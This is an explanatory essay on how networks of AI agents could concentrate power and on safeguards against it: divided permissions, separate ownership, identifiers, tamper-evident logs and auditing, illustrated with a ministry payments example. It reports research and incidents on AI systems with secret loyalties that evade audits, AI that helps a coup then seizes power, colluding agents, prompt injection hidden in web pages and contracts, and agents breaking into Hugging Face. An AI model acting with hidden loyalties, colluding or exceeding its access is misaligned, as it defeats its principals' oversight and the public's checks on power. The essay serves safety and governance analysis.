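# Architectural limits on networks of AI agents as a check on the concentration of power

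## How could networks of AI agents concentrate power?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools or sending messages. In an agent network, several agents exchange messages, share data or hand each other tasks. Such a network can do work that once took an office full of people, so the person or group directing it may need far fewer people to agree. Architectural limits are one proposed safeguard against the power a network could give whoever directs it. Engineers would build the network so that outsiders can see and question how it works, and so that each agent can do, access and pass on only what its task requires.

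Agents are already common in large organisations. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures do not measure how much authority the agents hold. Consumers are adopting agents too. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

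### The parts of a network

An agent acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organization such as a company. What the agent can do depends on its permissions. Each permission is a software-enforced right to take one kind of action or read one kind of data. For example, an agent might have permission to read invoices but not to move money. Many networks have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results.

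A ministry could make its payments this way. An official asks for a new cleaning contract for the regional offices. The orchestrator passes the job to an agent that drafts the contract, then to one that approves or rejects it, then to one that pays the supplier. A fourth agent keeps the records.

| Part of the network | What it may do | What it may read |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Write a contract and submit it | Suppliers' offers, the budget |
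| Approving agent | Approve or reject a contract | Submitted contracts, the spending rules |
| Paying agent | Send money to a supplier | Approved contracts, bank details |
| Record-keeping agent | Add entries to the records | Contracts, approvals, payments |
| Orchestrator | Assign tasks and pass on results | The progress of each task |

The ministry owns this network and is the principal of every agent in it, though it rents the AI models and servers from a platform company. The four agents have separate duties, like four officials, but their single owner can easily change that division of labour. An administrator acting for the minister could rewrite all their instructions in an afternoon, or give the drafting agent the power to approve its own drafts.

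Other networks have many owners. When a household's shopping agent bargains with a shop's sales agent, the two agents serve parties with opposed interests, and neither party can give orders to the other's agent. Power can still concentrate in such a network because some participants are far better equipped than others. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) describe agents as delegates that act for people, whereas earlier software mostly helped people act for themselves. They say a user's advantage depends on whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They cite negotiation studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently outperformed a weaker consumer agent. A company with thousands of strong agents has that advantage in all its negotiations at the same time.

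### Who could end up holding the power

Power is concentrated, in the sense used here, when a few actors can decide important outcomes and others can no longer refuse, contest or reverse them. A ministry may spend billions without concentrating power in this sense if courts can block its payments and parliament can audit them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, similarly treats the effects of concentrated access to AI as dependent on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. It also notes that AI can shift power between people without acting independently, even when the technology works exactly as its operators intend.

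Not every large gain in power is illegitimate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks them to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether the power remains subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether the person is acting openly. A party could win an election fairly and openly but still concentrate power afterwards by ignoring the courts.

The owner of a network is the most obvious holder of the power it concentrates. A minister could use the payments network to steer public money to political allies, and no official would be in a position to object.

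The platform company could also gain power, since it runs the systems on which the owner depends. It could cut a customer off, favour one customer over another, or change how the agents behave. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, financial institutions and major software platforms as gatekeepers, because an agent is of little use without access to the systems where business happens. A platform company can also make money from this position. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

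The agents themselves could also end up with the power if they came to decide outcomes that no human could correct. AI safety researchers call this loss of control, and it can occur independently of the other two failures. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a formal study of agents that run a state's computing infrastructure, observe that a faction or a provider may have full control of the agents after the lawful principal has lost it. The lawful authorities may still own the hardware in that case. Testing only whether humans can stop the agents would miss this problem, because the faction or provider could stop them.

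Power can also pass from the people who seize it to the AI systems that helped them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to take over a state. In one scenario, the plotters succeed with AI systems that only appear to share their aims, and the systems later seize power for themselves.

### Why rulers have needed other people

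Suppose a minister wants to pay a friend's company for work it never did. In an office staffed by people, someone has to draft the false contract, someone has to approve it, a cashier has to release the money and a bookkeeper has to record it. Any of them can refuse, call a journalist, or leave the file at the bottom of a pile and hope the minister forgets about it.

Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. Anthropic similarly observes that illegitimate seizures of power become difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to go along.

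Officials have reasons besides conscience to refuse unlawful orders. As O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) explain in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, US law protects government employees who refuse to break it, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Leaks also matter, and the three legal scholars credit people inside the government with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the secret programmes in the Pentagon Papers and the Snowden files.

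Delay takes the least courage of these checks and is perhaps the most common. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture that draws partly on experience as a US Justice Department lawyer, Rozenshtein (2025) describes a federal bureaucracy that is very hard to govern. Civil servants have great freedom mainly because nobody can supervise millions of employees. A shortage of staff has also kept governments from using all their legal powers. To show how quickly that can change, Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing video, in which 20 people using AI now do what once took 2,000.

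AI agents don't provide these checks by default. They have no careers to protect or prison sentences to fear. O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to optimise agents for obedience and build them to keep secrets, and add that agents may finish an unlawful action before a court can order them to stop. Some experimental evidence supports the concern about obedience. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that, in a study of cheating published in *Nature*, machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from helping with a coup, but the finding is directly relevant to the case of the minister and the false contract.

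The need for human cooperation has never been a complete check on seizures of power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which found enough willing people, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes sufficed when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Removing the need for human cooperation would therefore remove an imperfect safeguard, and a plotter would not have to automate a whole army to benefit. A civil service that can stall unlawful orders can also obstruct an elected government's lawful ones, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a more responsive bureaucracy would help elected presidents carry out their programmes.

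### Three risk factors for a coup

Forethought's April 2025 report identifies three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier. It stresses that all three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time, and that the first two also require institutions such as armies and governments to deploy it. Rozenshtein, who writes about the gradual growth of presidential power rather than coups, thinks today's tools are enough for much of that growth.

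An AI system has **singular loyalty** when it openly obeys one person at the top of an institution over the institution's law and procedures. Forethought illustrates this with a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The president, who is commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes obey the president even when the order is illegal.

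In this hypothetical case, no one has to plan a coup at the start. The president has a real claim to command the army, and the developers face a hard problem because it is unclear what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what the law is. Rozenshtein describes a civilian counterpart in which AI acts as the president's "cognitive proxy" and applies the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

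A **secret loyalty** is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its declared principal. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that a widely capable model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a mild example, and it counts as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it deliberately, since a model can pick up a bias by accident. Still, it shows that a deployed system can favour one person without telling its users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models that secretly favoured a particular politician, and auditors who did not know whom to look for could hardly tell them from ordinary ones.

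If the agent that makes payments in a ministry's network were secretly loyal to someone at the platform company, the ministry would be paying for a network that served that person. The network's owner might never find out. Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely to create such loyalties, because they control the source of the models.

**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use powerful capabilities, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, that nobody else has. Forethought expects this to happen partly because rising costs will leave fewer companies at the frontier. It also expects access to narrow inside each company as AI takes over the research and the human researchers leave. In Project Glasswing, a present-day example, Anthropic let critical organisations strengthen their defences before it deployed a model with much greater hacking ability. A post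 on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, calls the project a useful precedent but notes the drawback that a handful of private actors decided who could have a strategically important technology and who could prepare for it. Safety is one of the better reasons for keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, but doing so still puts those few in a strong position, whatever their motives.

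The risk factors also reinforce one another. A chief executive who has replaced engineers with openly loyal AI systems can order those systems to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, and no human employee is left to notice. If armies and ministries then buy those models, they will be using systems with the same secret loyalties.

### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

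One way to restore the lost check is to train agents to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The document also lists "hard constraints", including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Despite their name, these constraints are also trained dispositions, so they hold only as far as the training has worked.

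An architectural constraint is a limit that the system around an agent enforces, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Suppose the software at the ministry's bank rejects any transfer without a code that only the approving agent can issue. The paying agent then can't make a transfer on its own, even if it was poorly trained, a supplier has fooled it, or someone has made it secretly loyal.

Training has an advantage over simple checks when a case calls for judgement. A contract may satisfy every formal rule and still pay for the surveillance of journalists. A check on codes and amounts would let it through, but a well-trained agent that reads it might object. However, an agent can only judge what it sees. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a terrible outcome, and a network makes this more likely because each agent handles only part of the work. The paying agent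 sees an approved contract and a bank account, but not the twenty other contracts that went to the same family.

Architectural limits have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can stop an agent with bad intentions, but they can't ensure that an agent uses its permissions well, and they are only as secure as the process for changing them. If the minister's administrator can switch off the bank's approval check, the check constrains the four agents but not the minister.

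## What do proponents propose, and how does their argument run?

The agents in the ministry's network can check one another because each does only part of the work. The idea of building AI this way predates today's agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. At the time, writers on AI risk worried mostly about a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. Drexler argued that a collection of bounded services could do what such an agent could, and that people could manage the risks more easily.

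### The open agency model

*The Open Agency Model*, a short 2023 essay by Drexler, describes how a group of AI systems might take on a large project, such as building a factory. People state the goal, and several models each write plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults. Different agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler has humans choose among the plans, with AI systems advising them.

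If one system plans and another acts, the planner has to write down its plan, which an agent that does both could keep hidden. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. In a later comment, Drexler accepted that models might exchange messages no human can read while they draft and test ideas, because the final plan must still call for concrete actions. Inspectors could read those actions, though a plan can list all the actions accurately without stating their purpose.

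The limits on time and money address a different worry, which is that an agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to gather money, computers and influence, since more of them will nearly always help. The agent has much less reason to do so if it has to finish one job by Friday on a fixed budget.

None of this requires weak AI. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the most capable model available could fill any or all of the roles.

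Drexler was mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control. The essay mentions dangerous agents under human direction only in passing, and it does not settle which humans choose the plans. If the minister chooses them, an open agency would give the minister better plans and carry them out reliably.

### Bounded agents and controlled modularity

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the concentration of power. This position paper argues for a direction of research and reports no new experiments. The researchers describe their proposal as closely aligned with Drexler's AI services. They put more weight than Drexler on components that are themselves agents, able to plan, bargain and respond to incentives, because designers can govern such agents with methods societies already use for people, such as contracts, reputation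 and voting.

Proponents call an agent bounded for a set of goals when some limit on its information, architecture, resources or available actions stops it from achieving all those goals perfectly, or from pursuing them without giving anything up. The same agent can be bounded for one set of goals and not for another. A calculator is as good as anything at the arithmetic it supports, but it can't prove a theorem. A narrow agent may therefore be extremely capable at its job.

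The definition alone covers almost every real agent, including every human being. The proposal adds that designers of a bounded multi-agent system deliberately limit its components and plan the connections between them.

To limit an agent, designers have to know what its ability depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs. One looks up the current position in a table of past positions and plays the move that worked best before. The other calculates ahead. Extra computing time strengthens only the second program, while the first improves only with more memory or more recorded games. A cap on computing time would therefore restrain only the second program.

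Bounds can be hard or soft. Hard bounds include a fixed list of permitted actions, a cap on computation, a permission system and a ban on outside communication. Soft bounds discourage some behaviour, for example by penalising large side effects or rewarding an agent for settling for a good enough result. Only hard bounds are architectural constraints in the sense used here, because an agent can overstep a soft bound whenever the gain outweighs the penalty.

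The main design principle is **controlled modularity**. Each agent should have a scope that others can understand, covering what it can observe, infer and do, and what it is trying to achieve. Designers define that scope with permissions, fixed message formats, and records of where data came from and what each agent did. In Hyland and colleagues' example of a company's AI assistant, no single agent within it should be able to read both private data and untrusted web pages and also send messages freely outside the company, because a malicious web page could then trick the agent into sending the data out. Similarly, the ministry's drafting agent reads offers from outside suppliers, so it should not also be able to send money.

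All these limits are meant to keep a modular system from becoming what the paper calls a "de facto monolith", in which one part has enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest.

### The argument about power

The paper makes its case about power in four sentences. With the assumptions that its other sections supply, the argument runs as follows:

1. Single, general-purpose systems tend to join capability, authority, data, tools and economic transactions at one point of control.
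2. This raises the stakes if someone captures that point, misuses it or changes its policy alone, or if it simply fails.
3. Designers can divide these functions among limited agents without losing the competence that made the system useful.
4. The functions stay divided when the network is running.
5. Power therefore becomes more distributed and easier to contest.

The claim about a single point of control is plausible, but the work Hyland and colleagues cite for it, on dependence on cloud companies and competition in the AI industry, is about something slightly different, the power of companies. A company can have such power without relying on one general-purpose agent. It could rent out a thousand narrow agents from its own data centres and still be able to switch them all off. A general-purpose model also doesn't hold power just because it is general. If a clerk uses one to polish letters,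 it has no authority over anything. An agent gains authority when its owner gives it many permissions, and owners have an ordinary reason to do that, since using one agent with every permission avoids having to hand work from one agent to the next.

An agent that has every permission can do more damage if it is tricked. Suppose a single agent drafted, approved, paid and recorded the ministry's contracts. A fraudster who tricked it could steal money and falsify the record at once. If the tasks were split among four agents, the fraudster would have to get past several of them.

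Dividing a process makes it harder to misuse but can make it easier to obstruct. An improper payment has to get through every step, whereas control of any one step is enough to stop a proper payment. If the minister's allies controlled only the paying agent, for example, they could hold back money for the courts.

### Splitting the work without losing competence

Proponents first point out that human organisations such as firms, markets and scientific communities do things that none of their members could do alone. Drexler observes that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands everything involved.

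Hyland and colleagues also illustrate how this might work for AI with a chart that has one axis for each ability, such as coding, planning and knowledge. Each axis has a level that a task requires and a level beyond which a system could do harm. A general-purpose model built to handle many tasks will cross many of these danger levels. Two specialists, one strong in coding and the other in planning, might together cover what the task needs while staying below the danger levels.

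The researchers acknowledge that this picture depends on two simplifications. It assumes that the abilities of separate agents combine in a simple geometric way, and that danger comes from too much of one ability. In practice, moderate amounts of several abilities may be dangerous together. For example, a network with a little knowledge of a bank's security and a fair ability to write convincing emails may be able to do what neither would allow alone.

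How much competence a system loses when its work is split among agents depends on the task. Hyland and colleagues report that several agents tend to suit work that can be done in parallel or divided into roles, while a single agent may do better where success depends on keeping the whole context in view or reasoning through a long sequence of steps. Processing payments fits the first description well, and governments divided that work among officials long before AI.

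**Some tasks need generality.** Hyland and colleagues accept that open-ended research, complex strategic planning and work that crosses several fields are hard to divide, and that specialists can fail badly when conditions change. They would keep general agents and humans for such tasks, and choose deliberately which components should be general instead of making them all so.

That answer is reasonable as engineering but awkward for the argument about power, because strategic planning is among the capabilities that Forethought fears a small group might keep for itself. If planning is an exception, the network's most powerful ability may stay in one agent, and whoever directs that agent has a large advantage over everyone else.

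Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had already made a more general objection. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares addressed it to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that the portrayal might be unfair. Soares argued that if engineers split AI into separate services, either none of the services will have whatever makes intelligence powerful, and they won't matter much, or one of them will, and its makers will face the whole problem of alignment inside that service. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue its makers' intended aims, and Soares expects it to fail when a system's abilities suddenly grow.

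Drexler replied that the argument was about collusion and had never assumed limited intelligence. Even very capable systems would struggle to conspire if designers gave them different training and rival roles, since any one of them might defect. On this view, a highly capable planner with bad aims is tolerable because equally capable critics will look for flaws in its plans.

The reply answers the charge of weakness, but it does not show that the capable part will have good aims, and it makes safety depend on the parts staying independent of one another. That independence requires real diversity among the models, which will be hard to arrange if only a few companies make models that are capable enough.

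Soares also expects undivided systems to become dangerous before people using divided ones can do anything about it. Drexler answers that systems working on bounded tasks could help to build strong defences first. The defenders would move first, could gather very large physical resources and could restrict what possible adversaries get. This may be a good answer to the danger of runaway AI, but the person or government commanding those defences would hold an extraordinary amount of power.

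Hyland and colleagues come close to Drexler's position when they discuss abilities that are both useful and dangerous, such as persuasion and strategic reasoning. They concede that designers may be unable to remove the danger from these abilities and keep them useful. They propose separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposal from approval, because these have to be combined before harm occurs.

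This claim is easier to defend than the one about competence. Making an agent good at planning budgets but bad at planning fraud is often difficult, while denying a planning agent access to the bank is fairly easy. The ministry could use the best planner on the market and only let it submit proposals. A planner much more capable than the agents reviewing its proposals may still be able to talk them into almost anything.

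### Keeping the parts apart

Someone or something has to coordinate the agents, and the coordinator is an obvious place for power to concentrate again. In the ministry, the orchestrator can't approve or pay for anything. But if it also writes the instructions for each task, it can tell the approving agent that a contract is urgent and that the usual checks are complete. If there are several approving agents, it can learn which is the most lenient and send doubtful contracts to that one. It could do this without exceeding its permissions.

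Hyland and colleagues raise this objection themselves. An orchestrator with unlimited information and authority, they write, would recreate the risks that the design was meant to avoid. They suggest several remedies:

- **A narrow mandate.** The orchestrator may only route tasks. In the ministry it would pass each contract on unchanged and could not add instructions.
- **Several independent orchestrators.** Each one checks the others' decisions.
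- **Open rules for allocating tasks.** If the rule says that contracts go to approving agents in rotation, an inspector can see when one agent receives too many.
- **Escalation.** The orchestrator refers decisions that matter for safety to a human or to a certified system.

The narrow mandate is the simplest of these, and it may be enough for routine work such as processing payments, which needs little judgement from the coordinator. But a coordinator that can only follow a fixed route will not manage a changing project well. Adding orchestrators brings back the question of who settles disagreements between them. The paper accepts that some networks may need to spread coordination over several agents or institutions, in nested structures.

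Escalation to a human comes closest to restoring the old check, because it involves someone who can refuse. Its value depends on who that person is. A civil servant with legal protection might stop a payment to the minister's friend, but the minister's chief of staff probably would not.

A capable orchestrator is only one way that separate agents could come to act as a single system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even when neither could reach it alone. A reader who commented on Drexler's essay described a slower process, in which agents come under pressure to win larger budgets even if each is mostly well behaved. Government departments behave in much the same way.

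The parts may also share a weakness from the start. Hyland and colleagues stress that the benefit of several checks depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose three agents examine each contract and each misses one false contract in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same false contract only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three run on the same model and share a blind spot, they may all miss it one time in ten. A secret loyalty in that model would be worse, because all three agents could approve exactly the false contracts that mattered to the person it served.

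### One owner or several

Splitting work among agents divides power only if different parties control the agents, a condition the argument so far omits. The ministry owns all four of its agents, so the minister can undo the split at any time.

Suppose instead that the national audit office owns the approving agent and the central bank owns the paying agent. Even if the software is identical, the minister now has to persuade or replace people at two institutions outside the ministry to get a false contract approved and paid.

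| Who tries to misuse the network | All agents have one owner | Agents have separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster who tricks one agent | Gets that agent's permissions only | Gets that agent's permissions only |
| The minister | Can change the permissions or merge the roles | Needs the other owners to agree |
| The company that supplies every agent's model | Can alter all the agents | Can still alter all the agents |
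| The agents themselves | Have to act together across the split | Have to act together, which is harder if their owners chose different models |

Separate ownership offers little protection if the owners share a supplier, so they would need different suppliers too. They would also need to be independent of one another in practice. If the minister appoints the heads of the audit office and the central bank, for example, the three owners may act as one.

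Hyland and colleagues note that different parties can own the components and train them on different data. They hope this will spread economic benefits and let more people decide whose interests the agents serve. They also acknowledge that owners can collude, one participant can pose as many, and a powerful group can capture the body that makes the rules. But in the passage on power, they say only that bounded agents may "potentially" have distinct owners. Separate ownership is the most important part of the design for checking the power of a network's owner, yet a network can meet their definition of a bounded multi-agent system without it.

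They conclude only that such systems can "partially decouple" the functions that a single system joins. They write that this "does not remove political or institutional risk" but can make power more distributed, contestable and governable. They do not consider bounded networks preferable in every case, and they say the field's most important open problem is developing a theory of when several agents outperform one. They also do not expect the market to produce well-bounded networks on its own, because developers have strong incentives to build one product that serves many uses and gathers the data in one place.

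## How can outsiders see and question what a network is doing?

The division of work in an agent network can break down without anyone outside noticing. If the minister's administrator lets the drafting agent approve its own drafts, payments will still go out on time and suppliers will have no reason to complain. In an office staffed by people, an auditor could ask the cashier privately what was going on, but auditors of agents depend on records and on having a right to see them.

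### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. It describes three ways to obtain this information.

An **agent identifier** shows that an AI agent took part in an interaction, and sometimes which agent it was. It might be a watermark in an image or a line at the top of a request to a bank's computers. It can link to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The ministry's bank could refuse a transfer request from any agent whose card does not list permission to make payments. A network may run hundreds of copies of one model, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate, lasting identifier for each running copy.

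In **real-time monitoring**, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the software has to decide at once. It can also detect patterns across agents, such as thousands of them moving money quickly, which could overload a market even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

A company could monitor a network closely and still have no records to show an auditor a month later. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging, but still checked automatically for abuse.

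An **activity log** is a stored record of what agents received, did and sent. It can hold anything from brief summaries to every input and output. Logs may have to outlast the agents, because some harms appear only after an agent has finished its work.

The deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The ministry's deployer is the platform company. The bank sees only its own dealings with the paying agent.

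| Measure | What it captures | Who normally holds the information | If users run the agent themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent took part, and possibly which one and for whom | The deployer attaches it, and chosen parties such as banks can see it | Services can refuse agents that lack one |
| Real-time monitoring | Rule-breaking or unusual activity as it happens | The deployer and the services the agent uses | Cloud companies can look for large deployments, and services can watch their own traffic |
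| Activity log | Inputs, actions and outputs | The deployer has the fullest log, and each service has its own part | The user has the fullest log, and each service still has its own part |

When a user downloads a model and runs it themselves, no separate company acts as the deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest two substitutes. If the user rents computers, the cloud company can notice an unusually large deployment and ask for proof that the customer keeps records. Banks and other services can also require an identifier for access. This requirement could push users towards a few approved companies, so the researchers suggest free software for creating identifiers and independent bodies to certify them, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates.

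These substitutes leave gaps. An agent can avoid a service's interface for software by clicking through the website as a person would. An agent on a private computer that uses no outside services leaves no trace with anyone else. A government with its own data centres would be the user, the deployer and the cloud company at once, so only the banks, suppliers and citizens it dealt with would have outside records of its network.

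### Who answers for an agent

An identifier that leads only to a piece of software is of little use to an auditor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes **identity binding**, which is verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. The link should extend to any agents that an agent creates, because the original agent could otherwise split a harmful task among them and leave no trail back to itself.

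Many organisations lose this link from the start because they let an agent use an employee's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log. An official whose name appeared on a false contract could blame the agent, and the minister could blame the official.

**Certification** means a third party vouches for a claim about an agent, for example that it can use only certain tools or that a human reviews its actions. Permissions are easier to certify than future behaviour because an inspector can read them in the system's settings. They are also easy to change, so a certificate has to expire or be revocable.

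The certifier may also be careless or captured by those it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because the websites that most needed a good reputation had the most reason to buy a certificate.

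A registry can bring this information together. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design developed at a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. A person or company registers an agent with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it. Anyone dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry about particular parts of the agent's profile, such as what it may do and who authorised it. A neutral body keeps the most sensitive data in escrow and releases it only through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

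This design works well for tracing a scam to a company but less well for abuse inside an institution. The ministry is the legal person responsible for all its agents, so the registry could list the ministry for every payment, which would be correct but unhelpful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registration that also ties an agent to the legal documents that define its authority. An auditor could then compare what the agent did with what it was lawfully empowered to do. The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems has a narrower purpose and records only the system and its provider.

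### What a query needs

A network is queryable if engineers have built it so that an authorised outsider can ask about its actions, reasons and permissions and get answers that can be checked. Making a network visible does not make it queryable, since a ministry could publish ten million lines of its logs without anyone being able to find out who ordered a payment. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which assesses a municipality's recruitment tool, points out that a rejected candidate who asks why is asking about the whole process, including the criteria and the competition, not just the algorithm.

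An auditor can answer a question about a network only if its log records the relevant events. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and a human approved the second attempt. Without those events, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or got around the rule.

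They also prove a simple result about such gaps. Checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agents complied, they broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains, the outcome is always the third, however many entries there are. For example, if a log records that someone approved each contract but not which agent did, it can't show whether the agents followed a rule against approving their own drafts.

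The record also needs protection against tampering. One method is to link the entries with hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data and that change if the data change. The hash of each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the latest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, so the later hashes no longer match. Nian and colleagues rank this kind of log above one that only forbids deletions, and below one whose entries also carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

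A signature proves who vouched for an entry, but the entry may still be false. If the ministry has both the signing key and the only copy of the log, it can also rewrite the log and sign the new version. Requiring the ministry to send the log's latest hash to the audit office every evening would make this much harder, because a rewritten log would not match the hashes the office already has.

Keeping such records need not slow a network much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and writes a signed, linked record of the decision. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

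Even when good records exist, an auditor needs a right to consult them. Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: full access, access through approved searches, and access to particular records after showing a compelling need. A law may require a ministry to keep logs without letting anyone outside it ask questions about them. A right of access is also of little use if the official who decides whether a need is compelling works for the minister.

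Finally, an auditor needs evidence besides the agents' own account to check their answers. After agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*. It did not have to rely on what the agents or OpenAI said.

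Payment systems can be designed to create this kind of evidence. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is a specification for purchases by AI agents that treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user approves a signed "mandate" stating what the agent may buy or pay, and the seller and the payment company return signed receipts. AP2 requires ordinary software, not a language model, to carry out the checks. Because several parties have copies of these records, an investigator can compare the agent's version of a purchase with the payment company's.

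### Answers without full access

A ministry's logs contain suppliers' trade secrets and citizens' bank details, which gives it a defensible reason to deny auditors access. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) studies ways to answer a question without revealing all the underlying data. Structured transparency means enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

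Sharing data so that outsiders can inspect a network raises three problems. Once someone has a copy of the data, its owner can't control how it is used. Sharing one fact can also reveal others, as when a customer shows a driving licence to prove their age and reveals their address too. Appointing a trusted inspector helps with both problems, but the inspector then knows a great deal, and someone else has to watch them.

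Suppose the audit office wants to know how much the ministry has paid to companies owned by the minister's relatives. The ministry doesn't want to disclose all its payments, and the auditors don't want to reveal whom they suspect. A technique called secure multi-party computation lets the two sides calculate the total together without showing each other their lists. Trask and colleagues call this input privacy.

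The answer itself can reveal too much. If the auditors ask for the total paid to twenty companies and then for the total paid to nineteen of them, they can subtract to find what the twentieth received. Output privacy requires protection against this, such as limiting overlapping questions or adding a little random noise to the totals.

The auditors also need to know that the ministry supplied its real log (input verification) and that the computer did the calculation correctly (output verification). They can check the log against the hashes the ministry sent earlier. The last component, flow governance, concerns who can change the arrangement. If the ministry could decide alone which questions the system accepts, it would reject this one. Requiring one key from the ministry and another from the audit office would prevent either from changing the rules alone, although the ministry could still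 block new questions by withholding its key.

These calculations work well for checking totals and matches, but judging whether the approving agent overlooked obvious signs of fraud requires reading the contracts. An AI reviewer could read them inside a sealed system and report only that three looked suspicious, with their entry numbers. It could then be deleted, along with any trade secrets it had learned, whereas a human inspector would remember them.

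The auditors would have to trust the reviewer, however. A supplier could hide text in a contract telling the reviewer to report nothing, or the reviewer might run on the same model as the approving agent and miss the same problems. Auditors could test the reviewer by planting false contracts among the real ones, and could use a second reviewer from another company. They would also need the right to open the entries a reviewer flagged, so that they could check its summary.

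### Tracing one payment

Suppose the bank's records show that the ministry made payment 4471, worth €480,000, to a cleaning company. An auditor asks who caused it and under what authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that whenever one agent gives another a task, the log should record both agents, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome, along with the earlier task that led to it. Leaving out the times, the log might look like this:

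| Entry | Follows from | Who asked whom | Task | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
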